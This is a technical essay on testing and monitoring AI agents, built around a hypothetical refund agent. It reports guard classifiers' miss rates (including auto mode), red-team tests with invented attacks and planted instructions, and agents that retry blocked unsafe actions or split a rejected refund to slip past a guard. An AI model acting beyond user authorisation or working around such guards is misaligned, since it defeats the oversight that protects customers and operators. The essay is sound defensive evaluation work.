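Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%) and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. It missed so many partly because it exempts some kinds of action from the classifier, and 93 of the 253 actions were exempt. On the other 160, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

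The guard's precision in this test was 55%, far above the 2% in the refund example, although its recall and false-positive rate were both much worse. More than half of the actions were unsafe, so even a poor guard would have raised many correct alarms.

Ji and colleagues also measured how many whole tasks the agent completed safely. The share was 29.7% without a permission check and 32.8% in auto mode. It rose from 43.8% to 59.4% for tasks that involved restarting services, but fell slightly for clearing out stored files. In an exploratory comparison, auto mode caught more unsafe actions when requests concerned production systems or other high-impact areas, but its false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. If this pattern holds more widely, a team should measure false positives separately for its highest-stakes actions, because an average over all actions would understate their rate.

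The test used a single model, one run per request and the version of auto mode available in April 2026. An AI judge labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed with the judge on 44. Even if it was wrong about the other six, the miss rate would change by less than 1.5 percentage points.

### Why one guard has so many miss rates

Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used different kinds of cases. Other tests of auto mode have produced still other figures:

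| Cases | Number of dangerous cases | Share missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Invented attempts to leak data (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Invented attacks, after improvements to the guard (Anthropic and Apollo Research) | Not published | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the tester experiment (Anthropic) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real actions beyond what a user had authorised (Anthropic) | 52 | 17% |
| Actions on requests with unclear limits (Ji and colleagues) | 142 | 81% |

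Much of the range comes from how hard the cases are. Sending a password to an unknown website is dangerous almost regardless of what the user wanted, whereas cancelling a job is dangerous only if it is the wrong job, and the guard may lack the information to check. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

The tests also measured different things. Ji and colleagues counted every unsafe action that got through, including those the classifier never saw. That is the figure that matters to users, while the classifier's own miss rate is more useful to engineers trying to improve it. Finally, the guard changed between tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with invented cases, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting. The miss rate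 fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

Other guards err mostly by blocking work they should allow. *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should ask for permission, cites a study in which AI models wrongly held up authorised work far more often than they allowed unsafe work.

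### A benchmark for the guard itself

A guard's published error rates are therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on another agent's failures. If the refund guard caught only 19% of mistakes, as auto mode did in the test by Ji and colleagues, and kept its 0.4% false-positive rate, the shop would lose about $720 a month instead of gaining $6,960. The shop needs to test the guard on refund decisions before relying on it.

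To measure recall, the team should give the guard prepared bad calls, because a good agent may make too few on its own. In a test of planted instructions that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of the attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so the guard had almost nothing to prevent. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which tested four coding agents, had a similar problem. A guard refused requests in only 5 of 90 steps, all with the same agent.

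The prepared calls should include difficult ones, such as a $260 refund whose only approval on file is for another order, and harmless counterparts, such as a $260 refund with the right approval. With 52 bad calls, the shop would get an interval about as wide as Anthropic's, and it would narrow to about 14–21% with 520 bad calls and the same miss rate.

The shop's own log is the best source for the false-positive rate. The team can run the guard on past calls without blocking anything, and an employee can review the ones it flags. Ten thousand harmless calls are barely enough to distinguish a rate of 0.4% from 0.3% or 0.6%. The team should report this rate separately from the rate on the difficult harmless calls, because a combined rate would depend on how many of each it included.

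*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) warns that when a test request spells out what the agent may do, the test measures text matching instead of judgment. It also notes that companies' own tests of their products cover a single agent on a closed set of cases.

Running such a benchmark can be cheap. Ji and colleagues ran their 128 sessions in about six hours for $16.09. Most of the shop's expense would be the time of an employee who knows the refund policy well enough to label the difficult calls.

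### Guards that give the agent another chance

Some guards give the agent feedback on a faulty call and let it try again. Naik and colleagues tested three such guards on the 580 scenarios of Guardian Agent Bench. The first checks a call's arguments, the second looks for a required call the agent has skipped, and the third looks for redundant or irrelevant calls. All three use Claude Sonnet 4.5 and run before each set of tool calls. If the agent hasn't fixed the problem after two attempts, the guard blocks the call and alerts a person.

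The guards raised the scores of all six models tested, with gains ranging from 2.8 points for GPT-5.2 Pro to 7.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. Adding safety instructions to the agent's prompt was cheaper but less reliable. It raised the score of DeepSeek-V3.2 by 5.5 points, made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.5, and slightly lowered the score of GPT-5.2 Pro.

For Claude Opus 4.5, Naik and colleagues also counted the scenarios whose outcome changed when guards were added. The agent succeeded in 30 of the 151 scenarios it had failed without guards, and failed two of the 429 it had passed. Some of the 30 might have succeeded on a second run without guards, because an agent's results vary from run to run.

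This trade looks excellent because 26% of the scenarios had failed to begin with. If only 1% of the refund agent's 50,000 monthly sessions failed, guards with the same rates would rescue about 99 failed sessions and spoil about 231 good ones. They would rescue more sessions than they spoiled only if at least 2.3% of sessions failed without them. That threshold is very uncertain, since two spoiled scenarios out of 429 are compatible with a true spoilage rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.7%.

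The shop might accept more spoiled sessions than rescued ones if a spoiled session only means that an employee takes over. But the counts come from one model in one software framework, and seven of the eight researchers work for Vectara, which sells a platform for agents. The shop would need to repeat the comparison with its own agent.

### What it costs to check for stale data

Guards against acting on outdated information are among the fastest to run. In Zheng and colleagues' database tests, checking the record's version at the moment of writing took a median of 0.10 milliseconds, checking only the facts that mattered for safety took 0.19, and writing without any check took 0.22. Computing time is therefore no reason to prefer one of these guards over another.

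The guards differed far more in how much useful work they prevented. The guard that checked only the relevant facts let the agent complete 74.4% of all actions safely, compared with 38.1% for the version check. A stricter guard, which blocked the action if anything in the database had changed, let it complete 29.0%.

A version check blocks more valid work when records change often. In a test with 16 other programs constantly changing the data, the check wrongly blocked 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless and 45.5% when 70% were. It would block many valid refunds at a shop whose employees often add notes to orders, but few at a shop whose orders rarely change.

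Another approach locks the record while the agent checks and writes. This raised the share of actions completed safely to 89.8%, but anyone else who needs to change the record has to wait.

A blocked agent may also try the same unsafe action again. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different explanations for a block and measured how often they repeated the action:

| What the agent was told | Share of blocks followed by another unsafe attempt |
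|---|---:|
| The version has changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version has changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A condition for the action is no longer met, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition is no longer met, with its current value | 1.6% |

The guard still has to stop every repeat attempt, because some attempts continue even with the best explanation. But a message such as "an employee has already refunded this item" is easy to write and would spare the refund agent many pointless calls.

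### Computing, delay and reviewers' time

Guards that use an AI model cost more than a database check. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an approval system for coding agents took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide on an action and 6.4 seconds at the 95th percentile. It cost $0.019 per task. If the refund agent's guard cost the same per session, the shop would pay $950 a month instead of the $600 assumed above. That would reduce the net benefit only slightly, but the delay might bother customers. Checking all six calls in sequence would add about 19 seconds to a session, while checking only the refund and the email would add about six.

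A guard can use much less computing power by running a simple check on everything and a more demanding one only on what the simple check flags. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Anthropic used this method to cut the computing overhead of another set of classifiers from 23% to about 1%. Those classifiers look for prohibited content in a model's answers, so the saving might differ for a guard on tool calls. For the refund agent, code could let through every call that only reads data, and the AI model would check the rest.

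Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank can't practically store and process every model call, reasoning step and tool call its agents make. They recommend logging more selectively and monitoring high-stakes uses more heavily. They also argue that companies can't replace monitoring with restrictions on what agents can do, because restrictions work only against failures that someone has predicted. A guard has much the same limitation because someone has to decide what it should block, so this argument mainly supports monitors that record what the agent does.

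People's attention may be the scarcest resource. If an employee spends five minutes on each of the 1,225 calls that the example guard holds in a month, the reviews take about 102 hours, or nearly two-thirds of a full-time job. Claude Code avoids most of this work by returning a blocked action to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. It involves a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The refund agent has fewer alternatives because there is no safer way to pay a customer who is owed $260. Most of its blocked refunds would therefore go to an employee.

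When a person makes the final decision, r in the formula has to cover the guard and the reviewer together. The guard in the example holds 25 of the 30 mistakes, but it prevents a loss only when an employee recognises the mistake and rejects the refund. To break even, the shop needs employees to reject about 30% of the mistakes that reach them. Anthropic's testers rejected 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. The shop's employees should be more careful than the testers, who had no warning that a command was suspicious. But 98% of the refunds they review would be harmless, so they could easily get into the habit of approving everything.

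## Assigning each failure type to a benchmark, a monitor, both or neither

A team that has applied the three tests knows whether a monitor can recognise a failure in time, whether a benchmark can count it, and whether a guard would be worth its cost. It can turn those answers into an assignment by following four steps for each type in its failure register:

1. Remove the failure through permissions or design, if possible, and test that the restriction works.
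2. For whatever remains, decide whether a monitor can recognise it before the harm and whether a benchmark can measure it.
3. If a monitor can recognise it, use harm and reversibility to decide whether the monitor blocks the action, alerts someone or only records it.
4. If neither a monitor nor a benchmark would work, give the agent less authority, require human approval, release the agent in stages, or don't use it for that task.

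The steps combine criteria from several sources, mainly Zhao and colleagues' division of evidence and Partnership on AI's three factors. Removing permissions comes first because it takes little work to maintain, with no reviewers needed and no false alarms.

### Removing the failure first

The refund agent can currently call the payment tool with any amount. The shop could change the tool's code to reject any refund that would bring an order's total refunds above $200, unless the approval system has a matching record. The agent might still attempt an unapproved refund of $260, but the payment wouldn't go through. This guard is simple, and if the code is correct, it has no false positives or false negatives.

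The code may not be correct, though. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 decisions involved in building a harness, the program that carries out a model's tool calls. For each decision, it gives a rule that should always hold, some ways the rule can break, and a test. For example, a step limit can fail if one of the harness's several ways of continuing a run skips the step counter. The test replaces the model with a script that triggers each way of continuing, then checks that the counter went up every time.

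Joshi also checked a self-built harness against a 30-item list based on these rules. Eleven items held, 14 didn't, and five weren't tested. This is one builder's assessment of one product, and an item counted as failed if any tested part failed. Even so, the result is a good reason to test a limit before relying on it.

The shop's test could include a $260 refund with no approval, a $260 refund whose approval belongs to another order, two refunds of $195 on one order, and a refund that the agent retries after a network error. A few dozen cases like these should be enough, rather than the thousands of runs needed to rule out a rare failure of the model, because the limit normally gives the same result for the same input.

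Design can also remove part of a failure type. If the order tool takes the customer's identity from the login and returns only that customer's orders, an instruction hidden in an attachment can't make the agent look up another customer's orders. Other people's personal data could still reach the agent, for example in a delivery note that mentions a neighbour. Design does less to prevent the agent from misreading policy, because interpreting the policy is the agent's job.

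### The two-by-two table

Whatever design leaves over goes into one of four cells:

| | A benchmark can measure it | A benchmark can't measure it |
|---|---|---|
| **A monitor can recognise it before the harm** | Benchmark to reduce the failure before release, live check for the rest | Live check, tested with prepared cases |
| **A monitor can't recognise it before the harm** | Benchmark before release, review of sampled sessions afterwards | Less authority, human approval, staged release or no deployment |

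A type belongs in the top row only if the team can name the rule that the monitor applies and the data it reads. If the monitor is an AI judge, someone should also have measured how often it detects the failure. To place a type in the left column, the team should be able to say what the benchmark's count would show. For example, a test of 500 large refunds gives a failure rate for large refunds only.

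Often only part of a failure type suits a benchmark or a monitor. The team can then split the type or assign its parts separately. For instance, a monitor can detect a change in date format at runtime, but not a change in what the date means.

The bottom-left cell includes sampled review because a benchmark contains only the requests the team thought of. Reviewers who know the policy can work out the correct answer for a real session after it ends. This is too late to help that customer, but it shows whether the benchmark resembles real use. Reviewing 500 sessions at five minutes each takes about 42 hours.

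### Blocking, alerting or recording

A live check should block an action when the harm is serious and irreversible and the check's calculated net benefit is positive. An alert is enough if someone can respond before the harm becomes permanent. A record is enough for small harms or for failures that the team can only fix in the next release.

Blocking has useful alternatives. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review about robots and vehicles, lists five possible decisions about a proposed action: authorise it, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback, or pass it to a person. For the refund agent, a fallback could be a ticket for an employee. Modifying a refund is riskier, because a guard that changes $130 to $40 has to verify that $40 is correct.

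A live check needs to test whether the agent's information is still valid. In a hypothetical example from the review, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres a second needs 0.95 metres to stop, but because a pallet blocks its view, it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear space. Its outdated map shows a free aisle. A check of the instruction finds nothing wrong with "move to the target pallet", and the motor controller accepts the speed because it relies on the same map. Only a check of the map's validity would stop the robot. The refund agent also relies on outdated information when an order changes after it reads the status.

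### When neither check works

Suppose someone invents a new attack that makes the agent tell a customer's former partner, "The parcel went to her new flat in Leeds." The message contains no name or order number, so a guard that searches for those details finds nothing. The benchmark doesn't include the attack because nobody on the team knew of it. Neither would catch this kind of disclosure, so it belongs in the bottom-right cell.

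Reducing the agent's authority is the most dependable response because it works even if nobody recognises the attack. An agent that can't read the other customer's orders has no information about the flat in Leeds to disclose.

Human approval helps only if the person can see something that the monitor can't detect. An employee who knows the policy may notice a wrong refusal. But nobody can recognise unequal treatment from a single session, so approving sessions one at a time wouldn't prevent it.

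Staged release limits how many people a failure can affect. If the shop starts with 1% of its sessions, the agent handles 500 a month. The team shouldn't conclude much from a first month with no observed failures, though, because 500 sessions are too few to reveal a rare one. Reviewers also have to read those sessions, since by definition no monitor would flag the failure.

If none of these reduces the risk enough, the shop can withhold the task and still use the agent for other tasks. For example, it could let the agent answer questions about deliveries but leave all emails about shared accounts to employees.

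### The completed register

Here is the result for the refund agent's seven types:

| Failure type | Live sign before the harm? | Measurable offline? | Assignment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund above the limit without approval | Yes | Yes | Limit in the payment tool's code, with a test of the limit | Code can decide every case |
| 2. Wrong decision from misread policy | No reliable one | Yes | Benchmark, plus review of sampled sessions | Grading needs someone who knows the policy |
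| 3. Repeated tool calls without progress | Yes, after some delay | Partly | Step cap, plus a benchmark count | Each repeat does little harm, but loops are common |
| 4. Acting on an order status that has since changed | Yes, outside the trace | Only if the test database changes mid-session | Fresh read before paying, plus a benchmark if the database allows it | Payments are hard to recover and the read is cheap |
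| 5. Disclosing another customer's data | For recognisable details | For known attacks | Restricted data access, a guard on emails and adversarial tests | Nobody can undo the harm, and each measure has gaps |
| 6. Slow loss of accuracy after a format change | For the change, not for each wrong decision | For anticipated changes | Format check and live statistics across sessions, confirmed by replay | Single decisions look reasonable |
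| 7. Unequal treatment of like customers | No | Yes, with paired requests | Paired offline tests, plus live statistics by group | Only comparisons reveal it |

Repeated calls need a benchmark as well as a step cap because they are so common. At the estimated rate, about 1,500 sessions a month get stuck, and employees would spend 125 hours handling them at five minutes each. The team should use the benchmark to find which slow or failing tools cause the loops and fix those tools before release. At runtime, code can detect a third identical call and send the agent a message identifying the repeated call. If that message resolves four-fifths of the loops, 300 sessions a month would reach the cap, and employees would spend 25 hours on them.

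The cap could be 20 calls, since a typical session has six. Joshi's harness, which does longer work, stops at about 100 steps. The shop's software should also record why each session ended, because Joshi warns that without a reason on record, a run that finished looks the same as one that failed. If the software marked capped sessions as "completed", its reports would show no problem while customers waited for their money.

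To handle the changed order status, the fresh read of the status and the payment have to happen in one operation, as in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. If nothing in the test database changes during a session, the team should leave this failure type out of the benchmark's results, because readers may mistake zero failures for evidence that the agent is careful.

Statistics across sessions can reveal a slow loss of accuracy fairly quickly because the agent handles about 11,500 sessions a week. If the share of claims it refuses rises from the normal 10% to 11%, a two-proportion test gives a z of about 2.5 after one full week, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. By then, the agent may have wrongly refused about 115 customers. The rise could also come from a real change in what customers ask for, such as a wave of late returns after Christmas.

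Replay can distinguish between the two explanations. The team reruns the agent on sessions from before the change, several times with the old tool output format and several times with the new one. If decisions differ more between the two formats than between repeated runs with the same format, the new format is the likely cause.

Paired tests are the first choice for detecting unequal treatment because they compare requests that are identical except for the user's group. Live statistics also cover groups and kinds of complaint that the team left out of the tests, but they can't prove that a difference is unfair.

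### One changed fact can change the assignment

Suppose the shop rewrites its refund policy so that a warehouse employee inspects every returned item and enters a fault code before the agent decides. Whether the jammed coffee grinder qualifies then depends on a database field, which a guard can compare with the agent's decision. Misread policy would move from the bottom-left cell of the two-by-two table to the top-left, and the shop could block wrong refunds instead of finding them in a sample. Customers would have to wait for the inspection, though.

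The problem of outdated order status could largely disappear if the payment system accepted only one refund per item. If an employee had already refunded the $40 kettle, the agent's second payment would fail, so a test of that rule could replace the fresh read for double refunds. Capping refunds at the value of the order wouldn't prevent them, because after one $40 refund on a $130 order, $90 would remain, enough for a second $40 refund. The shop would still need the fresh read for other changes, such as a customer cancelling a return.

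### How the FDA divides evidence about medical devices

Other fields have long had to decide which evidence must exist before release and which can come later. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides this for medical devices that need its approval before sale. *Balancing Premarket and Postmarket Data Collection for Devices Subject to Premarket Approval* (2015), an FDA guidance document that isn't legally binding, describes when some data can wait. The maker must always show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness before approval. Beyond that, the FDA may accept data collected after approval on rare harms, long-term performance, and types of device that it already understands well.

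Contact lenses show how this works for a rare harm. In the 1980s, the FDA approved some lenses for 30 days of continuous wear. A study then found a significant risk of severe corneal infection that rose with the length of wear, and makers voluntarily reduced the limit to seven days. In the late 1990s, they developed a material that let more oxygen through and asked for 30 days again. Severe infections were too rare to measure in a normal study before approval, so the FDA proposed a large study of related but milder problems before approval and a study of about 5,000 patient-years afterwards. By the 3/n rule, 5,000 patient-years without an infection would rule out a rate above about 0.06% a year.

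Some failures take years to appear. Pacemaker leads, the wires that connect the device to the heart, may stay in the body for ten years, and many of their mechanical faults appear only after several. The FDA asks for one or two years of data before approval and a five-year study of 1,000 patients after it.

Like the procedure, the FDA leaves to live use what would take too long to show in a test before release. As the milder eye problems suggest, when a failure is too rare to count in a benchmark, a team can count a more common event that leads to it. The shop could measure how often the agent follows any instruction in an attachment, even a harmless one, as well as how often it discloses data.

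Another FDA condition worth adopting is that evidence that a safeguard works can wait until after approval only if the safeguard isn't fundamental to the judgment that benefits outweigh risks. The shop should therefore test the email guard before release if it wouldn't release the agent without one.

Someone must also be able to enforce a promise to collect evidence later. The FDA can order studies and withdraw approval, and it warns that relying on later data could harm patients if nobody collects the data in time. A company that deploys an agent usually makes that promise only to itself. Before release, it should at least name the person who will review the sampled sessions and decide which result would make it switch the agent off.

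The FDA also lets makers hide part of a product's function until they have enough evidence for it. If a diagnostic test can detect both common and rare mutations but the data support only the common ones, the software can hide the results for the rare ones from users while the maker continues to study them. The shop could similarly let the agent decide claims about faulty goods while employees decide the rare claims about recalled products. The agent could record a decision on each recall claim without acting on it, and the team could compare those decisions with the employees' until it had enough cases.

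The comparison with medical devices is imperfect in several ways. A lens in its third year on the market is usually much like the one in the study, but a shop may change its agent's model or prompt every month. Each change weakens the evidence from earlier sessions. The FDA has since faced a similar problem, and Mirto and colleagues note that it now has final guidance on planning changes to AI-enabled devices in advance.

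The FDA's allowance for familiar technology is also hard to apply to agents, since a new model can fail differently from the old one even when it does the same job. A study of patients after approval mostly counts injuries, while a guard can prevent an individual action. The FDA's approach therefore supports waiting for some evidence but doesn't help a team choose between blocking and recording.

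### How ISO 21448 handles automated driving

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, is closer to the agent problem because it covers systems that cause danger even though no part has broken. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. The standard includes safety measures for design, testing and operation. The 2022 edition added a clause on operation, and its introduction lists monitoring incidents on the road among the measures for that phase.

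The standard divides driving scenarios into its own two-by-two grid, known or unknown and safe or unsafe. According to a glossary by the software company itemis, engineers deal with known unsafe scenarios by improving the function, sharpening its specification or restricting where it operates. They search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and real-world driving. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes the goal as showing that a vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown unsafe ones.

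This exposes a gap in the procedure for agents, which assigns only the failure types already in a team's register. To find other types, the reviewers who check sampled sessions for cases where the agent misread policy should also note anything else that looks wrong, and some of the benchmark's requests should come from people who haven't seen the register.

The standard can also help a team decide what rate of failure to accept. One of its examples derives a reasonable level of risk from traffic statistics, such as one accident per so many kilometres. Similarly, the shop could have reviewers grade 500 refund decisions that its employees made before the agent took over. A 2% error rate for the agent would be easier to accept if employees had misread the policy in 3% of cases than if they had misread it in 0.1%.

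The standard excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, so it offers limited guidance on data disclosure. An unsafe road scenario that occurs once in ten million kilometres will probably stay about that rare, so it is useful to show that it is unlikely. But an attacker who finds an equally rare weakness in the refund agent can exploit it every day. For attacks, the team needs adversarial tests and restricted access rather than an estimate of how often the scenario occurs by chance.

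An automated car that can't complete its trip can move into what the standard calls a minimal risk condition, such as stopping at the side of the road, but a refund session that stops halfway may leave a customer without money or an explanation. The closest equivalent for a refund session is a handover to an employee, which reduces the risk only if the employee takes over.

### What the EU AI Act requires

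The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before release, against metrics defined in advance, and to collect and analyse data on their performance throughout their lifetime. Providers of high-risk agents therefore can't rely on benchmarks or monitoring alone. The Act doesn't specify which failure types to test for and which to monitor, so the procedure is still useful.

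The dates changed in July 2026, when an amending regulation from the European Union entered into force. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* contains the new text:

| Systems | Main high-risk requirements, including testing, apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or their safety components, under the EU safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

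The monitoring duties are in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists them, along with the duty to report serious incidents, as in force since 2 August 2026. But both duties concern high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk apply only from the later dates, so it is unclear how much the monitoring duties require in practice before then.

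Most systems in use before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An early release may not exempt a company that plans to keep replacing its agent's model.

The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, since deciding refunds isn't among the listed uses. An agent that decided which customers could pay in instalments might be, because that can involve assessing their creditworthiness.

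The amendment also allows companies to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect bias in certain circumstances, but only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. A shop that wanted to compare refusal rates by ethnic group would therefore have to consider using invented pairs of requests first. This matches the assignment in the register, although the procedure led to it for a different reason.

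### Why not put everything important in both?

A team could skip this sorting by testing for every important failure before release and monitoring for it afterwards, which would avoid the risk of assigning a failure wrongly. Partnership on AI gives this approach some support by recommending several layers of controls. But it also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that badly calibrated monitors can overwhelm the people who respond to them.

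False alarms add up quickly as the shop adds guards to its refund agent. Suppose it builds a separate guard for each of the seven failure types, and each guard checks all six calls in a session with the 0.4% false-positive rate from the earlier example. If the guards' mistakes are independent, a harmless session has about a 15% chance (1 − 0.996⁴²) of triggering at least one false alarm, compared with about 2% for a single guard. Reviewing the roughly 8,400 false alarms a month from all seven guards would take about 700 hours, more than four full-time jobs.

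The completed register would take far less employee time, about 84 hours or roughly half a job, not counting the approvals that the $200 limit already requires. Employees would spend about 42 hours on sampled sessions and 25 on sessions that reach the step cap. A guard that checks only the 50,000 emails would hold about 200 harmless ones at the same false-positive rate, which would add 17 hours.

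Delays add up too. If seven AI-based guards each took 3.2 seconds and ran one after another on just the refund and the email, a customer would wait about 45 seconds longer. Running them at the same time would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the number of false alarms.

Some of the extra checks, such as runtime checks for misread policy and unequal treatment, would also detect very little, because those failures produce no reliable sign while the agent is running. A team that counts these checks as protection may give the agent more authority than it should.

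The objection is right when a failure causes serious harm and two checks catch different cases of it. This is why data disclosure gets restricted access, a guard and adversarial tests. To decide whether to add another check, a team can run the same prepared failures through the old and new checks. If the existing guard misses 17 of 100 and the new check catches ten of those, the new check adds a lot. If it catches only failures that the existing guard already stops, the shop would get more false alarms without preventing any more failures.

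## How the assignment changes what is measured and what is caught

Once a team runs a guard or starts optimizing for a benchmark, its measurements depend on more than the agent's behavior. The refund agent's failure count, for example, also depends on what the guard stops and which sessions people read. A team that overlooks this may think a worsening agent is stable, or credit a guard with preventing losses that would never have happened.

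### Scores with the guard on and off

Suppose the shop moves its agent to a new model, and the share of sessions in which the agent attempts a wrong refund doubles from 1% to 2%. The guard catches 83% of those attempts. If the team tests each model in 2,000 trials, it can expect these counts on average:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Failures with the guard off | 20 | 40 |
| Failures with the guard on | 3.4 | 6.8 |
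| Wrong refunds the guard stops | 16.6 | 33.2 |

The failure rate doubles in both settings, but with the guard on, the counts are so small that chance variation could easily hide the change from the team. The new model has about an 18% chance of showing no more failures than the old one with the guard on, and less than a 1% chance with it off.

The team still needs the score with the guard on, because it estimates the escaped failures, which are those that neither the tests nor the guard stopped. It also covers behaviour that appears only after a block, such as an agent splitting a rejected refund into two smaller ones. The score with the guard off shows how much the shop depends on the guard. If the guard stopped working for a day, the new model would cause nearly six times as many wrong refunds as usual.

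Comparing the two scores also shows where an improvement came from. If the team changes the agent's prompt and the guard in the same week and escaped failures halve, the score with the guard on can't show by itself which change helped.

The shop can't safely turn the guard off for real customers, so in production it has to rely on the intervention rate, the share of calls the guard blocks. This works well when failures are common. For the rare mistake in the earlier cost example, the guard correctly blocks about 25 calls a month and wrongly blocks about 1,200. If the agent made twice as many mistakes, total blocks would rise from 1,225 to 1,250, well within normal monthly variation. Employees would see the change only if they recorded which blocks were correct, because correct blocks would rise from 25 to 50.

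A fault that sets off alarms in every run can hide errors in a similar way. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, created 120 sets of fictional audit documents, planted one error in each of 100 sets, and ran an unfinished agent system on them all. One part of the system treated every document as an invoice, which produced about 46 alarms per run. The monitors' output looked the same whether or not the documents contained a planted error.

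This result follows largely from the design. The system never reported an error in any document, so the monitors had only indirect evidence, such as processing times and missing fields. Most of the findings that the method passed to people arose because the test counted hidden system files as documents. Even so, the experiment is a good reason to fix a constant fault before drawing conclusions from the number of alarms.

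### What would have happened without the block

Suppose the guard holds a $260 refund because it classifies the approval on file as belonging to another order. The hold saves the shop $260 if the guard is right and delays a customer's money if it is wrong, but the log entry is the same in both cases. Similarly, a lender never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

A hard limit largely avoids this problem, because any refund above $200 without approval breaks the rule by definition. The problem is serious for guards that make judgments, and it can distort how a team adjusts them. A shop that looks mainly at lost money sees the refunds the guard should have stopped and makes the guard stricter, while a shop that looks mainly at complaints sees delayed customers and makes it more lenient.

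The shop can learn more about its blocked actions in three ways:

| Method | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the session in a copy of the shop's systems, with the guard off | What the agent might have done next | The agent may behave differently the second time |
| Have an employee judge the blocked action later | Whether the action was right, given facts that emerged afterwards | The employee may be wrong or defer to the guard |
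| Run the guard in record-only mode, so that it notes what it would block but lets the action through | What actually happened | The harm is real |

Replay is most reliable when the decision follows fixed rules. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) describes two commercial products that rerun logged access decisions under a changed policy. The shop could similarly check last month's refund calls against a $150 limit to see exactly which ones the limit would have stopped.

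Replaying the agent is harder because its behaviour depends on the model version, the prompt, the available tools and the approval policy. If any of these has changed, the same recorded events can lead to a different result, called replay divergence. Even an unchanged agent may act differently on a second run, so the team should replay each session several times. If the agent completes the wrong refund in eight of ten replays and corrects itself in the other two, the block probably prevented a loss.

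The log also has to contain enough information to replay each block. The shop should keep the proposed call, the data the guard read, and the versions of the guard, model and policy. Solozobov tested simple checks that assume a record can explain a decision just because the record exists. A check that only looked for a trace overestimated what the record could explain in 75% of 64 cases. The cases were synthetic and their labels came from Solozobov's own rules, so this doesn't show how often real logs fall short.

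Delayed review suits refunds because the facts often become clearer within days, for instance when a warehouse employee inspects the returned kettle. Employees could review a random sample of 200 blocked calls in about 17 hours. If four of the 200 blocks were correct, the guard's precision would be 2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 5%.

Reviewers should judge the blocked actions mixed with allowed ones, without knowing which are which. They will still make mistakes. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, gives an idea of how much expert judgments can vary. Four maintainers of open-source software reviewed proposed code changes without being told who had written each one. They accepted only about 68% of the 47 human-written changes in the set, all of which the projects had already accepted. Refund decisions are probably less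 subjective than code reviews, but the shop could test its reviewers in the same way by including cases with well-established answers.

Record-only mode gives the most direct evidence, but it is acceptable only if the shop can tolerate the harm. It suits a new guard against repeated tool calls, since an extra week of loops does little harm. It is a poor way to test the email guard, because nobody can undo a disclosure of customer data.

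A compromise is to let through a small random share of the actions the guard would block. If the shop let through 5% of the 1,225 calls, about 61 a month, it would expect to lose around $500. Some outcomes would then be obvious, such as a second refund on an order that an employee had already refunded. But a customer who received $90 too much may never mention it, so someone would still have to review the payments.

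### Failures in sessions that nobody flagged

If a team improves its monitor using only flagged sessions, the monitor may get better at detecting the kinds of failures it already catches but still miss the kinds it missed before.

An audit sample can reveal those missed failures. Suppose the shop's reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen sessions that no monitor flagged and find three failures. The estimated rate is 0.3%, with an exact binomial 95% confidence interval of 0.06% to 0.87%. If nearly all of the month's 50,000 sessions are unflagged, about 150 contain a failure that nobody noticed, although the true number could plausibly be from 30 to 440.

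The sample also gives an estimate of the monitor's recall. Take the overpayment monitor from earlier, which correctly flagged 400 sessions and left 48,610 unflagged. If all three failures in the audit sample are overpayments, the monitor missed about 146:

recall = 400 / (400 + 146) ≈ 73%

The interval for the number of missed failures runs from about 30 to 425, so recall could be anywhere from 48% to 93%. The shop would know that the monitor is useful, but not whether it catches most overpayments or only about half.

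Reviewing more sessions narrows the range slowly. If the shop reviewed 10,000 sessions and found 30 failures, the interval for the rate would shrink to about 0.20–0.43%, but the work would take over 800 hours instead of 83. Combining several months of smaller samples is more practical, as long as neither the agent nor the monitor has changed much.

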